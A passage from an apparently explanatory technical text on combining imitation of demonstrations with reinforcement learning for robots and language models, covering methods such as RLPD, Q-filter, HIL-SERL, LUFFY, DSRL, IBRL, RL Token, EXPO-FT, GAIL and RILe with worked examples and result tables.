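This limits how wrong a guess can be but still lets the learner try the action. Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on three simulated hand tasks (spinning a pen, opening a door and moving a ball) with only 22 human demonstrations. It did better than the best earlier method, which had the full set of 500 recordings. Without layer normalization, RLPD made no progress on any of the three tasks.

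### Treating every demonstrated action as perfect

DQfD and RLPD both need the reward for each recorded step, but many recordings, such as logs of ordinary driving, do not include it. General Reinforced Imitation, or *GRI* (Chekroun, Toromanoff and colleagues, 2021), assumes that the expert is always right and gives every demonstrated action the same high reward. The demonstrated steps go into the buffer alongside the learner's own steps, which keep their real rewards. Training then treats both kinds of step alike, with no copying loss.

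An expert's error can mislead the learner. Suppose a car has stopped behind a broken-down vehicle. Waiting earns a real reward of 0 and steering round the vehicle earns 0.2, but the expert waited. A quarter of the stored steps in which a car waits there are demonstrations with a reward of 1, and the rest are the learner's own with a reward of 0. The critic fits the average, 0.25, so it rates waiting above steering round if later rewards are ignored. The learner's own experience can correct the error only if there is enough of it. If demonstrations made up a tenth of the waiting steps, the average would be 0.1 and the critic would rate steering round higher.

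DQfD would record the real reward of 0 for waiting, but its margin loss would still push the estimated value of waiting above that of the alternative. RLPD would also record the real reward, and it avoids this problem because it has no margin loss.

Chekroun and colleagues tried GRI with an expert that made such errors, the automatic driver built into the driving simulator CARLA. It sometimes hit things, ran red lights or got stuck for hundreds of frames. About 10% of its recorded actions were poor, and the team left them in. They then tested the learner in dense traffic, in a new town with new weather. Despite the errors in its demonstrations, it covered 52% of the road without a crash, compared with 40% for a learner that had the same amount of practice but no demonstrations. A third learner, with a third more practice and no demonstrations, covered 46%. That learner matched or slightly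 beat GRI in weather it had trained in, so the demonstrations helped most in unfamiliar conditions.

A demonstrated action that works for the expert can also be wrong for the learner. In a simulated running task, the expert moved by jumping, which requires speed. The learner got full reward for recorded jumps before it could walk, and it kept falling over. After a slow start, it ended up well ahead of a learner without demonstrations. Chekroun and colleagues found that about 20% demonstrations worked best in their simulated movement tasks, and that shares of 50% or more did significantly worse.

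### A copying loss that switches off

A copying loss can also hold a policy back when the expert is imperfect. Suppose the best force for pushing the plug is 10 newtons, the expert used 6, and a policy that uses x newtons gets a return (x − 10)² below the maximum. If training adds a penalty of (x − 6)² for departing from the expert, the policy settles at 8 newtons, however long it trains. Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019) proved more generally, in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, that under certain conditions a fixed penalty for departing from an imperfect expert guarantees a policy worse than the best one.

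Their remedy is to replace the penalty with a limit on the policy's distance from the expert, and to loosen that limit after each update. If the limit starts at 1 newton and grows by 5% each time, it passes 4 newtons after 29 updates. The policy can then use the best force, and the demonstrations no longer affect it. Their method applies the same principle but measures distance by comparing the situations the two policies visit and the actions they take there.

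DAPG's fading term and this loosening limit both apply to the whole task at once. Yet an expert may be excellent at picking up the plug and clumsy at inserting it. Nair and colleagues therefore introduced the *Q-filter*, which decides separately for each recorded step whether to copy it. Their policy returns a single action π(s), and the copying loss is

L = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))]

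The last factor is 1 if the critic rates the expert's action above the policy's, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the plug rests on the rim and the expert slid it 3 mm to the right. Early in training, the policy would slide it only 1 mm. The critic estimates a return of 0.6 for the expert's movement and 0.4 for the policy's, so the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4 and training pulls the policy towards 3 mm. Later, the policy has learned to slide the plug 5 mm, which works better, and the critic estimates a return of 0.7. Because this is higher than the expert's 0.6, the filter sets the loss to zero. Without the filter, the loss would be (5 − 3)² = 4 and would pull the policy back towards the expert's worse movement.

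However, the filter relies on the critic's estimates, which can be wrong. If sliding 5 mm actually wedges the plug and the 0.7 is an error, the filter switches off a demonstration that would have helped. The filter also switches abruptly, so when the two estimates are nearly equal, a tiny change in either turns the whole pull on or off. *SCAPE* (2021), a robotics paper that uses the filter, warns that the resulting oscillation can prevent the policy from settling.

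Nair and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that stacks blocks. They recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality, some of which included dropped blocks. With a reward only for a finished stack, the policy built a stack of three in 99% of attempts. A plain imitator succeeded in 1%, as did a policy trained by cloning and then by ordinary reward training. The second policy lost the copied skill almost at once because its critic was untrained.

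The copying loss contributed more than the filter. Without the loss, learning to stack three blocks took about twice as long, and the arm never learned to build taller stacks. It placed one more block and stopped, because continuing risked knocking down blocks that had already earned a reward. The filter sped up learning with three blocks but gave mixed results on taller stacks. The evidence for taller stacks is weak because the team only had enough computing power for one or two runs of each.

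### Starting from the middle of a demonstration

A demonstration also includes situations that a learner might take millions of steps to reach by itself, and in a simulator the learner can start from them. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, placed their program near the end of a recorded game and let it practise from that point. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score for the rest of the game, they moved the starting point slightly earlier in the recording. They repeated this until the program was playing from the beginning.

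In the earlier version of the plug task, with 20 steps and two possible actions at each, random attempts from the start succeed about once in a million. If the learner instead starts one step from the end, it finds the right action in about two attempts. When the starting point moves back a step, the learner again has only one new action to find, because it already knows the rest. If one success is enough to learn a step, the whole task takes about 40 attempts and at most 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 movements. The number of movements grows with the square of the task's length, instead of doubling with each extra step.

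Montezuma's Revenge is a video game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. DQfD had scored 4,740 on it. Salimans and Chen recorded one game with a score of 71,500, and their program reached 74,500. It collected more diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which the demonstrators had not known about. Training maximized only the game's score and included no copying loss, so the program was free to leave the recorded route.

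That score is higher than the demonstration's, but expert players score more than ten times as much. The demonstration came from Salimans and Chen, novices who used a tool to rewind the game and correct mistakes. The game contains no randomness, and when the testers added some by making the program repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. The method worked much less well on some other games. Training took 128 processors two weeks, which was too much computation for the team to repeat the run.

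Nair and colleagues also tried starting some attempts from randomly chosen points in the demonstrations. This raised the success rate for stacking six blocks from 4% to 32% but lowered it for three blocks from 99% to 89%. They suggest that practising too often from the later stages distorts the critic's estimates, so the method helps overall only when the learner would otherwise get stuck. With a real robot, someone would also have to build the half-finished stack before each of these attempts.

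Language models do not have this difficulty, because any piece of text can serve as a starting point. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies the idea to hard reasoning problems by giving the model the start of an existing solution. If a proof has eight steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the proof in 0.4% of attempts, and a group of 16 attempts contains a success only about 6% of the time. If it starts with the first six steps in place, it succeeds in 25% of attempts, and 99% of groups contain a success. The model can then learn from nearly every group when trained with the group method that DeepSeek used for R1.

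### Corrections during practice

DAgger requires the expert to label the situations the learner reaches, but it is often easier for a person to watch and take over when necessary. According to Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, a takeover shows the learner that the situation was bad and how to get out of it. When the person does nothing, the learner's behaviour is presumably good enough. Their system used both signals and learned to avoid collisions in a driving task from about one minute of human control.

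HIL-SERL combines reward training with human corrections on real robots. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which builds on RLPD. For each task, the team first trained a network to recognize success from camera images and used its output as the reward. They then recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and let the robot practise. An operator watched and used a 3D mouse to take over when the robot got stuck or was heading for trouble. These interventions were frequent at first and became less so later.

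HIL-SERL keeps demonstrations and practice in two separate stores and draws half of each batch from each. Corrections go into both stores, while the robot's own steps go only into the practice store. Because the demonstration store is small, training samples each correction often. But HIL-SERL has no copying loss, so it uses corrections only as evidence about what works, and the critic can learn that an operator's movement led to a poor result. RECAP, by contrast, labels every correction as good.

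Luo and colleagues advise operators to make short, specific corrections. If a person repeatedly steers the plug all the way into the socket, the critic overestimates the value of the situations where the person took over, because the robot cannot yet finish the job from there. This can make training unstable.

The table gives a selection of the results. The imitator learned from the same number of human-guided episodes as HIL-SERL.

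| Task | Training (hours) | Imitator's success | HIL-SERL's success | Imitator's time | HIL-SERL's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting part of a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
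| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | – | – |

The paper's summary gives training times of 1 to 2.5 hours, but the timing belt task took 6 hours. For the Jenga task, the robot used 30 demonstrations. It received no live corrections because a person can hardly correct the whip's motion mid-swing, so its success must come from reward and demonstrations alone.

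Luo and colleagues call the robot's speed superhuman. But the table compares the robot with an imitator, which can be slower than the person it copied, so the times are weaker evidence than RL-100's direct race against its demonstrator. Unlike imitation, HIL-SERL's training does reward finishing quickly, because it discounts later rewards.

More recent systems refine how the learner uses corrections. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the critic's estimates for actions close to those a person chose, and tests this on five real tasks that each start from 20 demonstrations. Other systems bring corrections to vision-language-action models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes two: ConRFT, which combines behaviour cloning with a critic, and HAPO, which uses human interventions to steer the model away from poor movements. It criticises such systems for learning the entire task through reward training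 when they could treat its stages differently.

### Mixing expert solutions into a language model's training

In DeepSeek's group method, a language model learns nothing from a question if all its answers are wrong. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, add a stronger model's solution to the group of answers. Their method, LUFFY, uses seven answers from the model in training and one from DeepSeek-R1, which acts as the expert.

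If all seven of the model's own answers are wrong and the expert's is right, the average reward is 0.125. The expert's solution has an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong answer −0.125, so training pulls the model strongly towards the expert's text. If the model later gets six of its seven answers right, the average is 0.875, and the expert's solution has an advantage of only +0.125, the same as each of the model's own correct answers. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero. Like the Q-filter, this reduces copying where the learner no longer needs it, but one question at a time and without a critic.

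The expert's text needs different treatment from the model's own. Ordinary reward training works out how to change the model from an average over text that the model itself produced. Suppose that at some point in a solution the expert writes "check this" half the time, while the model would do so 1% of the time. Averaging over the expert's text would count that choice 50 times too often. The standard correction, called *importance sampling*, multiplies each word's contribution by the model's probability divided by the expert's, which is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 here. (Language models actually work with *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.)

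In practice, Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability to 1 everywhere. This saves computing time, lets them use existing collections of solutions and avoids problems when the two models divide text into tokens differently. Each token's weight is then just the model's own probability π. But the pull on a token is at most proportional to π(1 − π), which is about 0.01 for a token with a 1% probability and 0.25 for one with a 50% probability. The model therefore learns about 25 times more from the familiar token than from the unfamiliar one, although unfamiliar tokens may be what it needs to learn. In tests, the model's answers quickly lost variety because training mostly reinforced what it already tended to write.

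LUFFY counters this by replacing the weight π with

f(π) = π / (π + 0.1)

The pull is now at most proportional to f′(π) · π(1 − π), where f′(π) = 0.1 / (π + 0.1)². This is about 0.082 for the 1% token and 0.069 for the 50% token, so the unfamiliar token now has slightly more influence. For a 0.1% token it is only about 0.01, so the model still learns slowly from text it would almost never write.

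These weights no longer correct for the difference between the two models the way true importance sampling does, so they are best judged by their results. Yan and colleagues prove that a version of the method with bounded weights converges, but only to a point where training stops changing the model, and the model may not be good at that point.

The researchers used LUFFY to train a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on about 45,000 problems, each with a solution from DeepSeek-R1 that an automatic check had confirmed. The model scored 6.4 percentage points higher on average than earlier reward-trained models across six mathematics tests, and 6.2 points higher on three tests of other subjects. With a weaker starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reward training worked only on simplified problems, while LUFFY also worked on harder ones.

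Part of the gain must come from the expert's solutions, which ordinary reward training does not use. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later work, classifies LUFFY as a form of *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The gains were measured against other models of a similar kind, so they do not show that the small model outperformed its expert.

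Starting from partial solutions can avoid the reweighting problem. If the expert's text is only an opening, the model trains only on the continuation it writes itself, and the ordinary group method applies. *Reuse your FLOPs* compares this approach with LUFFY, which it reruns with the same mix of seven answers and one expert solution. It still had to tune the constant in LUFFY's weighting, and chose 0.1 after also trying 0.01 and 0.2.

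## Keeping the imitator fixed and learning a small correction

Most networks that have learned from reward on real robots so far have been small. A vision-language-action model has billions of parameters, and developers want to keep its ability to recognize objects and follow instructions across many tasks. The RECAP method of Amin and colleagues retrains an entire model of this kind in rounds of hundreds of attempts. A common alternative is to freeze the model and train a much smaller network to correct it.

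The main reason to freeze the imitator and train only a small correction is that robot time is scarce. Each attempt takes time and wears the hardware, so a practical method has to learn within a few hours. A small network can run hundreds of updates a second on the robot itself, so it can learn from one attempt before the next. Freezing the large model also rules out catastrophic forgetting in it, since its weights do not change.

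Training the large model is also technically difficult. Many robot policies are diffusion policies, which turn noise into a movement through a series of steps. Training one on reward in the usual way requires tracing the effect of each weight back through every step, which is slow and numerically unstable.

A small network may be enough because the errors are often small. For example, a model might pick up a plug, carry it across the table and then miss the socket by half a millimetre. Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Policy Decorator* that slight adjustments can often bring a straying imitator back on course, and they found that only a few critical situations needed adjusting.

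### Adding a correction to the imitator's action

In Policy Decorator, the robot carries out the sum of two actions:

a = π_base(s) + π_res(s)

Each action is the sum of the frozen imitator's output and a correction from a small *residual policy* trained on reward. Each component of the correction must lie between −α and α. If the imitator moves the plug 3 mm to the right when 3.4 mm would line it up, a residual policy with α = 0.5 mm can supply the missing 0.4 mm. With α = 5 mm it could do so too, but its first corrections, which are random, would move the plug so far off target that almost every attempt would fail and earn no reward. The limit applies to each movement, so a larger error can still be corrected over several steps if the imitator does not undo the corrections.

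The system also phases in the corrections during training. At each step, it applies the correction with probability ε, which rises steadily from 0 to 1, and otherwise uses the imitator's action alone.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg with 3 mm of clearance, using two kinds of imitator. The corrected policies reached near-perfect success on every task tested when they were given exact positions instead of camera images. They also kept the imitator's smooth movements, whereas policies trained on reward alone tend to move jerkily. Training the imitator itself on reward generally worked poorly, which the team attributes partly to an untrained critic. Without the limit and the gradual start, corrections improved one kind of imitator on three of six tasks and did badly with the other.

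These results come from simulation, where large amounts of practice are easy to get. Xu and colleagues note that the method needed millions of steps, and at 50 steps a second, a real robot would need more than five hours of nonstop practice for each million.

### Steering the noise

A diffusion policy's behaviour can also be changed by choosing its initial noise instead of correcting its output. In one common version of these policies, all the randomness is in that noise, so the same noise in the same situation always produces the same movement. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) train a small policy to choose the noise, a method they call DSRL.

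Suppose the noise is a single number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the plug touches the rim, the imitator slides it if the number is above 0.84, which happens about 20% of the time, and pushes otherwise. If sliding earns more reward, the small policy learns to supply a number such as 1.2, and the arm slides every time. The small policy's action is the noise, and the frozen model is part of its environment. Training does not require access to the model's weights, so the method could improve a proprietary model through its public interface.

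Many noise values lead to the same movement, as all those above 0.84 do here. One version of DSRL uses this fact by training two critics. The first learns the value of movements, and the second learns the value of each noise sample from the first critic's rating of the movement it would produce. The arm then doesn't have to try every noise value. On one simulated task, this halved the practice required.

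On a real robot arm, an imitator trained on 10 demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 trials. After about 40 episodes of practice with DSRL, it succeeded in 9 of 10. RLPD, given the same demonstrations and amount of practice, succeeded in none, even when a person corrected it. Wagenmaker and colleagues also used DSRL to steer π₀, a public vision-language-action model with 3.3 billion parameters. It switched on a toaster in 18 of 20 trials after 80 episodes, up from 5, and put a spoon on a plate in 19 of 20 after 65 episodes, up from 15. There were few trials, but the gains on the cube and the toaster are too large to attribute to chance.

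DSRL can make a rare movement common, but it can only choose among movements that the frozen model can generate. If no noise makes the arm wiggle the plug, the arm will never learn to wiggle it. A model trained on very similar demonstrations may offer little choice, and Wagenmaker and colleagues have no way to tell in advance how much a given model can improve. The quality of the demonstrations mattered less in their simulated test. Steering worked about as well for an imitator that learned from adequate operators as for one that learned from experienced operators, and with inexperienced operators the only difference was that it took longer.

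*OGPO* (2026), which argues for training the whole policy on reward, describes a stronger version of DSRL. This version draws several noise proposals, keeps the one the critic rates highest, and adds a copying loss on successful attempts.

### Letting the critic choose

Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, keep the imitator as a separate adviser. In their method, IBRL, the imitator proposes an action a_IL and a second policy, trained on reward, proposes a_RL. The robot carries out whichever the critic rates higher. The critic's training target uses the same choice in the next situation:

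r + γ max[Q(s′, a′_IL), Q(s′, a′_RL)]

Early in training, the critic might estimate a return of 0.5 for the imitator's slide and 0.2 for the learner's nearly random movement, so the arm performs the slide. Once the learner proposes something worth 0.7, the arm does that instead. The imitator's influence therefore fades separately in each situation, with no schedule to tune. The Q-filter of Nair and colleagues makes a similar comparison, but only at recorded steps, whereas the imitator can propose an action anywhere. Using the better proposal in the target also lets the critic learn the value of situations that only the imitator can handle so far.

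But if the critic's estimate for a good proposal from the learner is too low, the robot may never try it and so never correct the estimate. A softer version chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ). With β = 10 and estimates of 0.5 and 0.4, it still chooses the lower-rated action 27% of the time. Hu and colleagues found that random choice helped when the policy received exact positions but was unnecessary with camera images.

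On a real task, hanging up a cloth, IBRL did 2.4 times as well as the next-best method that learned from reward. After two hours of training, the earlier methods had not beaten the plain imitator. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the method to several agents working together, reports that IBRL succeeds 85–100% of the time on real robots with 10 to 50 demonstrations.

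IBRL keeps the imitator fixed, but its learner produces complete actions, and only the critic's scores limit how far those actions move from the imitator's. RL Token also produces complete movements, but it starts from the imitator's proposal and is penalised for moving away from it.

| Method | Input to the trained policy | Its output | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Decorator | Situation | Small correction | Adds it to the imitator's action |
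| DSRL | Situation | Noise | Carries out the movement the frozen model makes from it |
| IBRL | Situation | Complete action | Carries out this or the imitator's action, whichever the critic rates higher |
| RL Token | Summary of the situation and the imitator's proposed movements | Edited movements | Carries out the edited version |

### RL Token step by step

Xu and colleagues start from π₀.₆, a model that turns camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions into 50 movements, enough to control the robot for one second. They first fine-tune it on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations of the target task.

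At the same time, they build a compact summary for the small networks to work from. Inside the model, each piece of the input becomes a long list of numbers called an *embedding*. The embeddings z₁ to z_M hold much of what the model has extracted from the scene, but they contain too many numbers for a small network to learn from quickly. An added network, the encoder, compresses them into one vector, the *RL token*. Another, the decoder, has to rebuild the embeddings from that vector, and training minimizes the error

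L = Σ ‖ẑᵢ − zᵢ‖²

where ẑᵢ is the decoder's version of embedding i, given the RL token and the true embeddings before it. If the token left out the position of the connector, the decoder would tend to get the embeddings that depend on it wrong. After this stage, the team freezes both the model and the encoder.

Training on reward then begins with a new critic and a new policy, or *actor*. For three of the four tasks, each is a network with two layers of 256 units. Both receive the RL token and measurements such as the joint positions, together written x. Both handle movements in runs of ten, each lasting a fifth of a second. The hardest part of a task lasts 250 to 1,000 movements, so it takes 25 to 100 decisions.

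The critic learns to predict the target

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁹r₁₀ + γ¹⁰Q(x′, a′)

where x′ is the situation after the ten movements and a′ is the actor's next run. Suppose there is no reward during the run and the critic values the next one at 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.904 × 0.8, or about 0.72. News of a success at the end thus travels back ten movements at a time. The system in fact trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, which counters the tendency to overrate actions.

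The actor receives x and the frozen model's proposed run ã, and returns a run a. Its training minimizes

−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

The first term favours movements that the critic rates highly, and the second pulls the actor towards the proposal. Suppose the model proposes sliding the plug 3 mm, and the critic's estimate for a slide of x mm is 0.8 − 0.1(x − 5)², which peaks at 5 mm. With β = 0.1 the actor settles at 4 mm, and with β = 1 at about 3.2 mm. With β = 0 it would settle at 5 mm.

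If the critic is right, the pull lowers performance somewhat, as Jing and colleagues showed for fixed penalties in general. But a critic trained on a few minutes of data is often wrong about movements the robot has never tried. When Xu and colleagues set β to 0, performance fell more than when they removed any other part of the method.

An actor that sees the proposal could just copy it. To prevent this, training replaces the proposal with zeros half the time, so the actor must also learn to produce movements without it.

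The frozen model first works alone to collect initial data for the critic. After that, the model does the easy part of each attempt, such as picking up the connector, and a human operator decides when to hand over to the actor. The operator can also take over to correct the actor. The system then stores the operator's movements in place of the model's proposal, which pulls the actor towards the correction.

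### Four precise tasks

The robot had to drive a small screw with an electric screwdriver, fasten a zip tie, and plug in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Driving the screw was the hardest task. The screwdriver's tip is 10 cm from the robot's grip, so a one-degree rotation moves the tip by about 1.7 mm, but the task requires sub-millimetre accuracy.

Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. Xu and colleagues also tested the screw and zip tie tasks from the start, where a poor grasp can spoil the later steps. They report that success improved by 40% and 60% respectively, presumably in percentage points. The original model was already reliable on the charger and Ethernet tasks, and the gain was mainly in speed, with the hardest part going about three times as fast.

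The Ethernet task allows a direct comparison between the trained policy and the people who recorded the demonstrations. According to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the median attempt took 66 steps after training (1.3 seconds at 50 steps a second), compared with 146 steps (2.9 seconds) for human remote control and 228 steps (4.6 seconds) for the original model. Half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. On average, the trained policy was only about twice as fast as the original model, perhaps because a few slow attempts raised its average time. The operators may also have been able to go faster than they did when recording demonstrations.

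The trained policy was faster because it moved directly into the port, whereas the original model would approach, back off, adjust and try again. If the connector caught, the trained policy kept pressing and wiggled the connector in. None of the demonstrations contained this wiggle. Training took two hours, but only 15 minutes was robot data. Resets and other overheads took up the rest.

DSRL and a form of DAgger matched RL Token's success rate on the Ethernet task but improved its speed much less. HIL-SERL failed, but the test was harder than the one it was designed for, because it ran at 50 movements a second instead of its original 10 and without the box that normally confines the arm.

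### Correcting a model that keeps learning

*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) combines a bounded correction with selection by the critic. The vision-language-action model π₀.₅ proposes eight sequences of movements, and a small *edit policy* trained on reward adds a limited correction to each. The robot carries out whichever of the 16 sequences, original or corrected, the critic rates highest.

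Unlike the other designs, EXPO-FT keeps training the large model with its original imitation loss while the robot practises, and freezes only the image encoder. The reward still affects the model only indirectly, so the system never has to trace a reward signal back through the steps that generate a movement. Freezing the whole model saves computation, but when the team tried it, the system failed to reach 30 successes in 30 trials within the same amount of practice. The full system ran on two high-end data-centre processors.

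For each task, the team recorded 10 to 40 demonstrations and fine-tuned the model on them before practice began. The table compares the model after practice with that fine-tuned model and with HG-DAgger, in which a person takes over when needed and the model learns only by imitation.

| Task | Robot data (minutes) | Demonstrations only | HG-DAgger | EXPO-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a toy egg | 18 | 16/30 | 18/30 | 30/30 |
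| Hanging the first light bulb | 18 | 23/30 | 18/30 | 30/30 |
| Hanging the second light bulb | 35 | 21/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Plugging in the lights | 16 | 23/30 | 24/30 | 30/30 |
| Scooping sweets | 20 | 22/30 | 28/30 | 30/30 |
| Picking up a cube | 14 | 22/30 | 26/30 | 30/30 |
| Putting a flower in a bottle | 14 | 14/30 | 24/30 | 30/30 |
| Potting a pool ball | 18 | 23/30 | 14/30 | 30/30 |

The average was 19.1 minutes of robot data. This figure seems to exclude resets, computing and the original demonstrations, because the number of steps in each run, at ten movements a second, roughly accounts for the minutes. The gains over the starting model are large and consistent, though a policy that succeeds in 30 out of 30 trials could still have a true failure rate of several per cent.

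Human corrections sped up learning but were not necessary for the final result. In tests on the cube task, the egg task or both, EXPO-FT also reached 30 out of 30 without them, after considerably more practice. It did so even without a pre-trained model, again more slowly.

DSRL averaged 19 out of 30 on the four tasks where the team tried it, almost the same as the starting model's 18.8. Dong and colleagues think this is because DSRL can only use movements the model already makes. That explanation fits the theory, but DSRL also received no human corrections, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

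### Local corrections and the need for a judge

Small corrections help when the imitator is nearly right. Adjusting a movement by half a millimetre will not redirect a robot that is heading for the wrong socket. Small changes can add up to a new behaviour, as the wiggle shows, but RL Token learned the wiggle at a stage of the task where the model had already brought the connector to the port.

The corrections are also specific to a task. RL Token trains a new actor and critic for each task, under a fixed instruction, so a robot with ten such skills would need ten pairs and a way to switch between them. Xu and colleagues fine-tune the model on the task before they freeze it, which limits how much of its general skill freezing can protect. Dong and colleagues keep changing their model, and they tested it only on the tasks it had practised. DSRL's toaster and spoon experiments are the clearest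 case of adding a skill while leaving a general model intact, since π₀'s weights never changed.

All these methods need a way to judge success. For RL Token, a person labels every attempt and chooses when the hand-over happens, although the model can later learn to predict that moment. EXPO-FT uses hand-written rules, which the team found to be more than 95% accurate. For the cube, an attempt counted as a success if the gripper rose above a certain height with its fingers partly closed, as they would be around an object. Lifting another object of about the same size would also count. People judged the final trials, so errors in the rules could not inflate the reported scores. But during practice the robot learns whatever the rule rewards, and someone has to write and check a new rule for each task.

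## Turning demonstrations into a reward

The methods described so far need someone to supply the reward, as a game score, a person's verdict or a hand-written rule. Some things, such as a poem or a natural way of walking, are hard to score with a rule, but examples of them are plentiful. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer a reward from demonstrations and then train a policy on it. Whether that policy can outperform its expert depends mainly on what the inferred reward measures.

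### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward as given and finds a policy that earns a lot of it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Behaviour alone provably does not determine a unique reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

The *maximum-entropy* form narrows the choice. As Albaba, Christen and colleagues (2024) write it in *RILe*, the reward to look for is

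R* = argmax_R { E_expert[R] − max_π ( E_π[R] + H(π) ) }

Here E_expert[R] and E_π[R] are the average returns of the expert and of a policy π under the reward R. H(π) is the policy's *entropy*, which measures how random its actions are. The formula picks a reward under which the expert does well compared with the best rival policy, with rivals given a bonus for randomness. The bonus penalises the all-zero reward, because under that reward a purely random policy would beat any expert who acts consistently.

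Suppose the plug is touching the rim of the socket, and the expert slides it 90% of the time and pushes it 10%. Give pushing a reward of 0 and sliding a reward of r. The best rival then achieves log(eʳ + 1), so the quantity to maximize is 0.9r − log(eʳ + 1). This is −0.69 at r = 0 and reaches its maximum of −0.33 at r = log 9, or about 2.2. The policy that does best under this reward, with the bonus included, slides exactly 90% of the time, so it copies the expert's pushes too.

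Training on the same reward without the bonus would remove the pushes, because sliding always earns more than pushing. Dropping the bonus can correct an expert's occasional slips but not a consistent mistake. If the expert always slides the plug 3 mm when 5 mm would work better, the reward that best fits the recordings peaks at 3 mm.

The method is also slow because each time the reward changes, the program has to train a new policy on it and then compare that policy with the expert.

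### A classifier as the reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or *GAIL*, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, saves time by updating the reward and the policy together. It trains a classifier, known as a discriminator, to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. For each step, the classifier returns D(s, a), the probability that the step came from the learner. The learner's reward is −log D(s, a), which is high for steps that look like the expert's. After each round of practice, the classifier trains on the new attempts and the learner trains on the new reward. The whole procedure aims at

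min_π max_D E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where λ sets the size of the bonus for randomness.

In the earlier example of the plug on the rim, suppose the learner slides half the time. A perfect classifier, given equal numbers of steps from the learner and the expert, returns 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 for sliding and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 for pushing. The rewards are 1.03 and 0.18, so the learner starts to slide more. Once it slides 90% of the time, as the expert does, the classifier returns 0.5 for both actions and both earn 0.69.

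Now suppose that the learner improves on the expert and slides 99% of the time. It pushes less often than the expert did, so a push looks like the expert's work and earns 2.40, while a slide earns 0.65. Training therefore brings back the expert's mistakes, and with this reward the learner can do no better in the end than match the expert. Yu, Lyu and Tsang (2020) give the general reason in *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model*: demonstrations contain no information about how to do better than the demonstrations.

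GAIL still has an advantage over behaviour cloning because the learner practises. When it ends up in a situation the expert never reached, such as with a wedged plug, the classifier gives it a low reward, which discourages it from getting there again.

### RILe: a second agent that sets the reward

RILe, short for Reinforced Imitation Learning, puts another learning agent between the classifier and the learner. Albaba and colleagues call the two agents the trainer and the student. After each of the student's steps, the trainer receives the situation and the action and returns a number r between −1 and 1, which becomes the student's reward. The classifier then rates the same step, this time with D close to 1 if it looks like the expert's, and the trainer earns

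exp(−|(2D − 1) − r|)

If D is 0.9, the trainer gets a reward of 1 for giving the student a reward of 0.8, and a reward of 0.27 for giving it −0.5. Both agents learn by reinforcement learning at the same time.

According to Albaba and colleagues, this lets the trainer account for long-term effects, such as by rewarding a detour that will later bring the student closer to the expert's route. In a maze test, the area of high reward moved as the student improved, while GAIL's rewards barely changed. But the trainer's own reward gives it no clear incentive to encourage detours. That reward can never exceed 1, and a trainer that always returned 2D − 1 would receive 1 at every step. A perfect trainer would therefore just rescale the classifier's rating. If the shifting rewards help, it is presumably while the trainer is still learning to match the classifier.

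The hardest test used simulated humanoid robots that had to walk or carry a box by imitating motion-capture recordings, which contain body positions but no actions. The table gives scores on a scale where the expert gets 1,000. The last two columns show results with a stronger classifier from another method, DRAIL.

| Task | GAIL | RILe | GAIL with DRAIL | RILe with DRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, Atlas robot | 793 | 871 | 834 | 899 |
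| Walking, Talos robot | 442 | 843 | 788 | 897 |
| Walking, Unitree H1 robot | 950 | 966 | 941 | 996 |
| Walking, humanoid model | 181 | 831 | 815 | 528 |
| Carrying, Atlas robot | 669 | 851 | 517 | 317 |
| Carrying, Talos robot | 186 | 220 | 837 | 841 |
| Carrying, Unitree H1 robot | 635 | 788 | 797 | 910 |
| Average | 551 | 767 | 790 | 770 |

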